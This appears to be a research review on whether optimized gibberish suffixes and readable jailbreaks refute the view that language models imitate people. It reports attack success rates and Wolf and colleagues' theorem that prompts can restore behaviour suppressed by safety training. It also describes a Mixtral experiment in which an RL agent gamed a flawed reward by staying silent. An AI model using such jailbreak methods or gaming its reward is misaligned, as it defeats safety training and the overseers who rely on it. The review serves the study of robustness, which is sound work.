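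Gibberish suffixes optimized on other models may not help at all against the best-defended models. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Claude Sonnet 4 answered 5% of plain requests within 15 tries, but only 2% with GCG suffixes. GPT-4o answered 7% of plain requests and about twice as many with suffixes. Readable attacks worked much better. The best one succeeded on 98% of requests with GPT-4o and 60% with Claude Sonnet 4, though it had 36 tries.

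Hofer and colleagues found a similar gap with instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. On Qwen3-4B, GCG succeeded 24.1% of the time, while readable text written by another AI model succeeded 45.2% of the time. GCG had full access to the model, so poor transfer cannot explain the difference. A readable message that misleads a model might also mislead a person, so these failures are weaker evidence against the idea that the model imitates humans than failures caused by gibberish.

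### Models that reason before answering

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer reasoning protects OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. In some tests, the models had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, add one to the correct result, or multiply the correct result by seven.

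One attack was closely related to an optimized suffix. It adjusted the lists of numbers that the model normally gets from tokens, instead of choosing real tokens, so the search could make small changes, as with the pixels of an image. The researchers worked at OpenAI, so they could run the search on a model whose parameters are secret. The attack succeeded less often the longer the model reasoned, although the researchers had not trained the model against such attacks. The success rate also approached zero in many of the other tests. The main exception was harmful requests, where it was often unclear whether an answer broke the rules.

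These arithmetic tests are good evidence that a capable model can itself become less responsive to optimized input, possibly because it writes many words between the junk and the answer, so the junk no longer acts directly on the answer's first word. But the o1 models learned to reason through reinforcement learning, so their robustness does not show that better imitation of human text would have the same effect.

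Reasoning does not help every model equally. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) report in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that longer reasoning also made smaller open models more robust, but made them less robust when attackers had access to the reasoning. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already robust, and proposes that it helps more the closer an attack is to the training data. Gibberish is very far from ordinary training data, so if this is right, a model may need adversarial training before reasoning helps much. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) reports that attacks often succeed against the Phi-4 reasoning models, even though these models do well on reasoning tests.

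### The strongest current models

Outsiders can test the strongest closed models only with gibberish optimized on other models. In Hofer and colleagues' tests, attacks optimized on smaller open models did not transfer to GPT-5. Developers have since released stronger models.

That does not show that such models would resist a search run on their own parameters, since Llama-2-7B-Chat resisted only suffixes optimized on other models. An outsider also cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter around it. The companies could settle both questions by running the search on their own models with the filters switched off, as OpenAI did with o1 for one type of attack.

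The most useful version of that test for studying imitation would be a search for gibberish that makes a current model write a harmless sentence, because safety training does not teach the model to refuse such sentences. No company seems to have published such a test.

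## What the suffixes imply for the claim that models are bounded imitators

Optimized gibberish looks like a refutation of the idea that language models imitate people. Written out, the argument is short:

1. An imitator of people answers every input as some person would.
2. No person who would refuse a request agrees to it because gibberish follows it.
3. Some language models do.
4. Those models are therefore not imitators of people in the sense of premise 1.

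The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who wants to keep the imitation view has to reject or weaken one of them. Premise 3 is well supported, at least for small aligned models. Premise 1 states the bound on response, which is the strictest of the three bounds. Nobody seems to have tested premise 2, though it sounds obvious.

### Why the bound on ability survives

The suffixes are little evidence against a bound on models' abilities or on the content they write. Given gibberish, models have written threats, encyclopedia sentences and answers to requests they normally refuse, all of which people also write. Models can also answer questions about some scrambled text, which may be an exception to the bound on ability.

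We also can't tell much about how capable a model is from how it handles gibberish. A model that responds absurdly to every nonsense string could still play chess no better than the players it learned from, and a model far more capable than a person could handle nonsense as sensibly as any human reader.

The best-known argument against bounding models at human ability, which doesn't involve suffixes, is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. Yudkowsky imagines a model that has to predict the next word of every text on the internet. Some page probably lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes themselves. Whoever made the list only had to multiply 83 by 89 to get 7,387, but a predictor that sees 7,387 has to factor it to predict what follows, which becomes extremely hard for large primes. Predicting the results section of a scientific paper means predicting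 events that the scientists themselves may not have been able to foresee. Even silly words that a person makes up without effort are hard to predict, because guessing the next one would require knowing that person very well. Yudkowsky concludes that predicting text can require more than human ability.

Critics replied under the post that it compares two tasks without specifying how well each must be done. They argued that predicting what one's own eyes will see next is also endlessly difficult, and people do it just well enough to get by. Predicting web text almost perfectly is harder only because the required standard is higher. A later reviewer accepted the post's modest claim that human-level ability is not enough to predict text perfectly. But the reviewer found little argument for the bolder claim in the title, that the trained models are not imitators, since a training task does not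 determine what the trained system is like. The reviewer also thought the question had little practical relevance by 2024, because developers no longer trained their models only to predict human text.

The modest claim is enough to show that imitation training does not guarantee the bound on ability, but not that any particular model exceeds it. It also concerns a different weakness from the one suffixes expose. Yudkowsky worries about a model that predicts people extremely well, whereas a model that changes its answer because of a stray bracket is probably predicting them badly.

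The post also rejects the word "simulator" in its last line. The term comes from an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus. On the simulator view, a language model has learned how texts of every kind develop from a starting state, which the prompt supplies, much as the laws of physics describe how a system develops from its current state. The model can simulate many different writers but is not a writer itself, so the question of whether a person would respond in a certain way applies to the writer it is currently simulating. Gibberish might change which writer that is, or lead to text with no human writer behind it. Premise 1 is therefore a poor description of what such a model does. The view is also hard to test with suffixes, because almost any output could be a faithful simulation of something.

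### What a low average loss guarantees

Premise 1 requires human-like answers to every input, but training controls only an average. For a context x, let p be the probabilities with which people continue it and m the probabilities that the model gives. Their divergence is

D(x) = Σ p(y | x) · log [p(y | x) / m(y | x)],

where y runs over the possible continuations. This is the part of the training loss that a better model could still remove. The rest of the loss comes from the fact that people do not always continue a text in the same way.

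Suppose the average divergence is at most ε when contexts occur with probabilities q(x):

Σ q(x) · D(x) ≤ ε.

Since a divergence is never negative, no single term can exceed the whole sum. Therefore q(x) · D(x) ≤ ε for each context, and

D(x) ≤ ε / q(x).

With ε = 0.01, a context that makes up a tenth of all cases can have a divergence of at most 0.1, which is small. A string of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 10⁻⁴, has a probability of 10⁻⁸⁰, so the limit on its divergence is 0.01 / 10⁻⁸⁰ = 10⁷⁸.

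A limit of 10⁷⁸ is uninformative. If a model never gives any token a probability below 10⁻²⁰, its divergence for the next token cannot exceed log 10²⁰, or about 46, even if it is untrained. The figure of 10⁻⁴ per token is also high. It gives a 20-token string a probability of 10⁻⁸⁰, while the roughly 10⁹⁰ possible strings of that length have an average probability of 10⁻⁹⁰.

A bound of ε on the average divergence still means that contexts with a divergence of 1 or more make up at most a share ε of all cases, because otherwise they alone would push the average above ε. With ε = 0.01, the model is reasonably close to people in at least 99% of contexts, provided these come from the same source as the training text. A search program does not draw its strings from that source, and it can look directly for contexts where the divergence is large.

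For some strings x, the frequency q(x) is exactly zero. The probability that people continue x with y is the frequency of x followed by y, divided by q(x). For these strings that is 0/0, so the data do not define a human response. An experimenter could define one by showing the string to people, but would have to decide whether to ask them to continue a document or to answer a message, which Premise 1 does not specify.

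Even in common contexts, a low divergence makes answers that people would never give rare, but does not rule them out. Cohen and colleagues point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that training makes the divergence small in only one direction. Suppose people never answer a question about the capital of France with a pancake recipe, but a model does so 1% of the time and otherwise matches people exactly. The divergence above is −log 0.99, or about 0.01. If we exchange p and m, so that the average runs over what the model writes, the divergence is infinite because the model sometimes writes something that people never write.

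### Refusal as a departure from human text

A defender of the imitation view can also object that premise 3 relies on the wrong models, because a suffix that only removes a refusal may bring an aligned model back toward the web text it first learned to imitate.

A standard result about reinforcement learning supports this. Developers often reward good answers while penalizing the model for moving away from the pretrained one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible outcome of such training:

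π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(R(y | x) / β).

Here π₀ is the pretrained model, R is the reward for answer y, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the pretrained weather model gives a forecast half the time and declines half the time. Declining has a reward of 1, a forecast has a reward of 0, and β is 0.1. Training multiplies the weight of declining by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the probability of a forecast falls from one in two to about one in 22,000. It stays above zero because the exponential of a finite number is always positive. Real training only approximates this optimum, but it also tends to make unwanted answers rare without removing them.

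Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that under certain assumptions a prompt can always bring such behaviour back. They treat the model as a mixture of a badly behaved writer and a well-behaved one:

P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊,

where α is the share of the bad writer before any prompt. After a prompt s, the share becomes

α · P₋(s) / [α · P₋(s) + (1 − α) · P₊(s)].

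For example, suppose one weather clerk in a million ignores the rule against forecasts, and each sentence of a prompt is 100 times more likely to come from such a clerk than from an obedient one. The share of disobedient clerks rises to about half after three sentences and 99% after four.

The theorem gives a length that is always enough. If d is the least average divergence per sentence between the two writers, and δ is how closely the model's behaviour score should match the bad writer's, a prompt of

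[log(1/α) + log(1/δ) + log 4] / d

sentences will do. The length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, so making the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds just 6.9/d sentences. For Llama models and behaviours such as agreeableness, Wolf and colleagues estimate log(1/α) at 18 to 30 and d at 5 to 20. With values of 20 and 5, and δ = 0.1, about five sentences are enough.

Wolf and colleagues also tried this on Llama-2-13B-Chat. Since nobody can extract the bad writer from a real model, they trained a copy of the model to behave badly and prompted the original with the copy's sentences. The original's behaviour changed after about three sentences. For the pretrained version, the estimate of d was a fifth as large. They conjecture that safety training makes unwanted behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

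The result depends on three strong assumptions. The two writers must remain distinguishable however long the prompt is, the bad writer must behave badly after every prompt, and every sentence must have a true score for the behaviour. The theory is also incomplete. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives a limit that holds for every training method, given a fixed reward and base model, and describes such limits as largely unaddressed.

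The prompts in the proof are ordinary sentences that the bad writer might produce, so the theorem does not predict that gibberish will work. But the mechanism requires only a large ratio between P₋(s) and P₊(s). A string with a probability of 10⁻⁷⁰ under the bad writer and 10⁻⁸⁰ under the other would shift the odds by a factor of 10¹⁰, even though neither would ever write it. Training barely constrains probabilities this small, so a search might find strings for which the ratio is large by accident. This would connect the theorem to suffixes, but Wolf and colleagues did not test it.

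Premise 2 also has a weakness, because it is about one person changing their mind. A model of a mixture of people can change its answer without any of them changing their mind, because the prompt affects its estimate of who is writing. Even a perfect predictor should shift this way when the prompt consists of readable sentences that an unruly clerk would write. The shift is much harder to defend when the prompt is gibberish, since junk after a question about rain gives no reason to think the clerk is unruly.

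The objection therefore considerably weakens the evidence from the experiments on refusals, but not the evidence from the experiments on pretrained models, whose continuations also depended on tokens that mean nothing to a reader. The argument becomes stronger if premise 3 refers to pretrained models instead, but it then shows less, because nobody has measured how people would continue the same strings.

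### Text that no person wrote

The phrase "human text" is inaccurate because web collections also contain computer code, log files and other machine output. A model trained on them learns to predict these as well. The training text may therefore contain something like a given string even if a person would never write it.

*For Those Who May Find Themselves on the Red Team* (Shoemaker, 2025), a position paper on why literary scholars should study language models, describes how Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found odd tokens in a GPT model's vocabulary while looking for prompts that make the model produce a chosen token. When asked to repeat one of these odd tokens, the model might insult the user or produce a different word. Rumbelow and Watkins traced some of the tokens to public code, others to Minecraft log files, and others to usernames or to placeholders for figures in academic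 papers.

The leading explanation is that developers choose a model's vocabulary in a separate step before training. Some strings were common enough in that step to become tokens but did not appear in the training text, so the model never learned what to do with them. In the notation above, q(x) was zero for a single token. Shoemaker reports this as a hypothesis and notes that other commenters questioned how the two researchers measured similarity between tokens.

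Some of the strange behaviour is less surprising given that models also train on machine text. In a computer program, a missing bracket can change everything that follows, so a good predictor of code should react strongly to brackets. A model that carries some of this sensitivity over to a string of words and symbols may be imitating a source that is not a person. But this does not explain why a log-like string should make a model answer a question about the weather, since log files do not contain responses to requests. Shoemaker writes that adversarial attacks "exert pressure on the very idea that LLMs model language". The odd tokens suggest a narrower conclusion, that a model can predict most of its training text well and still have no sensible response to some items in its own vocabulary.

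### Contexts that only a search reaches

Someone could accept all this and still argue that it hardly matters, because nobody types these strings by chance. In Arditi and colleagues' experiment, random tokens of the same length did not suppress the refusal signal. For a model that serves ordinary users, average behavior may matter most.

The reply is reasonable as long as nothing pushes the model into unusual contexts. Attackers do this on purpose, but a model can also get there by itself, because its own output becomes part of its context. Cohen and colleagues, in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe an older result by Ross and Bagnell on this problem. If an imitator makes errors at a rate of ε in situations the demonstrator would reach, the guarantee over T actions is a limit of T² · ε errors rather than T · ε, because an early mistake can lead to situations the demonstrator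 never encountered. With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 actions, the limit is 10 errors rather than 0.1.

A suffix search changes the input until an improbable answer becomes likely. Reinforcement learning is also a search, but it changes the model until rewarded answers become likely. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* examines whether penalizing a model for moving away from an imitator keeps this training safe. Its proof concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which keeps every explanation of the demonstrator that the data have not ruled out and gives simpler ones more weight.

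For every candidate that describes how a person behaves, there is another that describes the same behaviour until some new event first occurs, and completely different behaviour afterwards. Both make identical predictions until the event, so no amount of earlier data can favour one over the other. If the second takes 100 more bits to write down, it keeps at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the first one's weight. An agent that switches to the different behaviour after the event therefore incurs a total penalty of at most about 100 bits, however long it continues and however safe the demonstrator was. If the reward is flawed, the agent may gain more from switching than it loses to the penalty.

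Gibberish would count as a new event of this kind. A particular random string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 300 bits to specify, so it is not an especially simple event. The event "the first message that ends in twenty rare tokens" is much simpler.

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with the pretrained model Mixtral. An agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, Mixtral wrote the student's, and the agent earned more reward the more positive the student sounded. Mixtral also served as the imitator, and the agent's total divergence from it over the whole conversation was limited to 10 or 20. With a limit of 20, the agent learned to say nothing at all. The student then said nothing either, which the reward program scored as neutral, and staying silent added almost no further divergence. With a limit of 10, the agent partly learned to do the same. When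 GPT-3.5 compared the conversations, it preferred the original Mixtral as the teacher to the agent with the limit of 20 in 88.7% of cases.

A divergence of 10 corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers with silence. If they are right, the agent stayed within a divergence of 10 from the model but was further than that from the people the model imitates. Suffixes exploit the same gap between a model and its human sources. The evidence is limited because the theorem concerns an imitator that no computer can run, and the experiment used a single task. The researchers say the experiment supports parts of the argument but does not directly validate the theorem.

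### Adversarial inputs for people

Premise 2 might be false. Optical illusions fool people, and a suitable string might affect a reader in a similar way. The closest evidence comes from studies that tested people on images designed to mislead machines.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, altered photographs so that ten image classifiers would mislabel them, such as by mistaking a cat for a dog. They showed each one to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds. People made more mistakes than when the same alteration was upside down, which suggests that its exact form mattered and not just the loss of picture quality. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane altered to resemble a dog. They picked the intended answer more often than chance. With unlimited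 time, people generally recognized the altered pictures.

A smaller effect remains even without time pressure. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two almost identical versions of a picture and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat. In three experiments with nearly 400 people each, participants chose the version that the classifiers scored higher about 4 to 6 percentage points more often than chance, but they did not mistake one object for another. A clerk affected in the same way would keep refusing but hesitate slightly more after one string than after another.

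Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, produced much larger effects. They used classifiers trained to resist small alterations as stand-ins for the human visual system, and searched for changes to pictures that would mislead them. With the largest changes tested in their main experiments, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original picture. When the changes targeted one of nine categories, people chose that category 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference. Changes found with ordinary classifiers had almost no effect on people.

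It is unclear how many of these answers are mistakes. If a picture of a dog has changed enough to show some features of a bird, "bird" may be a fair answer. Elsayed and colleagues therefore counted an answer as a mistake if it differed from the original picture's label, and kept the changes small enough that people with unlimited time still agreed with that label. They note that if a mistake meant any departure from human judgement, then by definition people could not make mistakes. Premise 1 also makes people the standard, so a person who reacted oddly to a string would only widen the range of what counts as human.

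Pictures that look like noise or abstract patterns resemble gibberish more closely, but the evidence that people and classifiers share a weakness to them is poor. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed a study in which about 90% of participants had agreed with a classifier's labels for such pictures more often than chance. Participants had chosen from 48 labels and agreed with the classifier on only about 10% of the pictures, compared with the 2% expected from guessing. In a new experiment with four options, where guessing would give 25%, people chose the classifier's label 49.8% of the time when the three alternatives were random, but only 28.5% when the alternatives shared the picture's obvious colours or shapes. For some kinds of nonsense picture, agreement was no better than chance.

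Nobody can run the same kind of search on a human reader, because a program can't compute a person's gradients as it can a model's, and a person remembers earlier attempts, while a model's parameters stay fixed. Even without gradients, a person would need 89 eight-hour days to read as many strings as a standard GCG run tries, at ten seconds per string. The search could use a language model as a stand-in for the reader, as Gaziv and colleagues did with classifiers, but nobody seems to have tried this with gibberish.

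The picture experiments suggest that premise 2 should be weakened to say that people are far less sensitive than models to inputs optimized on ordinary models. This is still enough to show that people and models respond differently, but it no longer assumes that people are perfectly robust.

### An imitator that can ask for help

The imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* avoids the problem with unfamiliar inputs by asking the demonstrator when its favoured candidate models disagree. It gives each action at most the lowest probability that any of these models assigns. If one of the models describes the demonstrator correctly, the imitator is therefore never more likely than the demonstrator to take a given action. For example, if the demonstrator would send the pancake recipe once in a billion times, the imitator would send it at most that often.

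Unlike ε / q(x), this limit does not depend on how common the input is, so it applies equally to a 20-token string of junk and a greeting. It relies on the assumption that one of the candidates describes the demonstrator correctly in every situation, including those that have never occurred. That assumption settles how a human would respond to gibberish. The designers must also choose a threshold c that determines which candidates count as favoured. The true candidate stays among them with a probability of at least 1 − c/w, where w is its initial weight. With w = 0.01 and c = 0.0001, this lower bound is 99%. But w is normally unknown, and Cohen and colleagues offer no general way to estimate it.

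A low threshold makes the imitator safer but more likely to ask. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step and A the number of possible actions, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

A · (24/w + 12) / c³.

Since the sum is finite, requests for help must eventually become rare, but the limit can be enormous. In the simulated travel agency, with equal starting weights for all candidates, it is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, although the imitator asked only about 487 times. The guarantee about dangerous events is also weak in practice. If an event is very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, squaring its probability lowers the imitator's limit only about eightfold. The guarantee also assumes that the world reacts the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose the action.

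The paper on reinforcement learning proposes using this cautious imitator in place of an ordinary one. The cautious imitator never overestimates the demonstrator's probabilities, so an agent that stays within a certain divergence of the imitator also stays within that divergence of the demonstrator. But the agent must sometimes stop and ask, and it may never perform as well as an unrestricted agent. The table compares the methods' guarantees.

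| Method | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining with a low average loss | Close to the training text in most contexts | New contexts come from the same source as the training text |
| Cautious imitator that can ask | No action is more likely than it would be for the demonstrator | A candidate describes the demonstrator correctly; a suitable threshold; the demonstrator is available |
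| Reinforcement learning close to an ordinary imitator | Anything impossible for the imitator stays impossible | The imitator rules out the dangerous actions completely, which a good Bayesian imitator seldom does |
| Reinforcement learning close to the cautious imitator | At least as close to the demonstrator as to the imitator | The same as for the cautious imitator; the agent may stop and ask |

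Nobody knows how to build the cautious imitator at the scale of a language model. Several separately trained models could stand in for the candidates. Many suffixes transfer poorly, so these models would often disagree about gibberish, and the imitator would then ask for help, as it should. Cohen and colleagues see such a group as a possible step forward, but they are reluctant to endorse it where a mistake could be catastrophic unless there is a strong argument that it covers every relevant possibility. Suffixes show why that condition matters, because a search program can optimize one string against all the models at once, and if it succeeds, the models will agree on an answer that no person would give.
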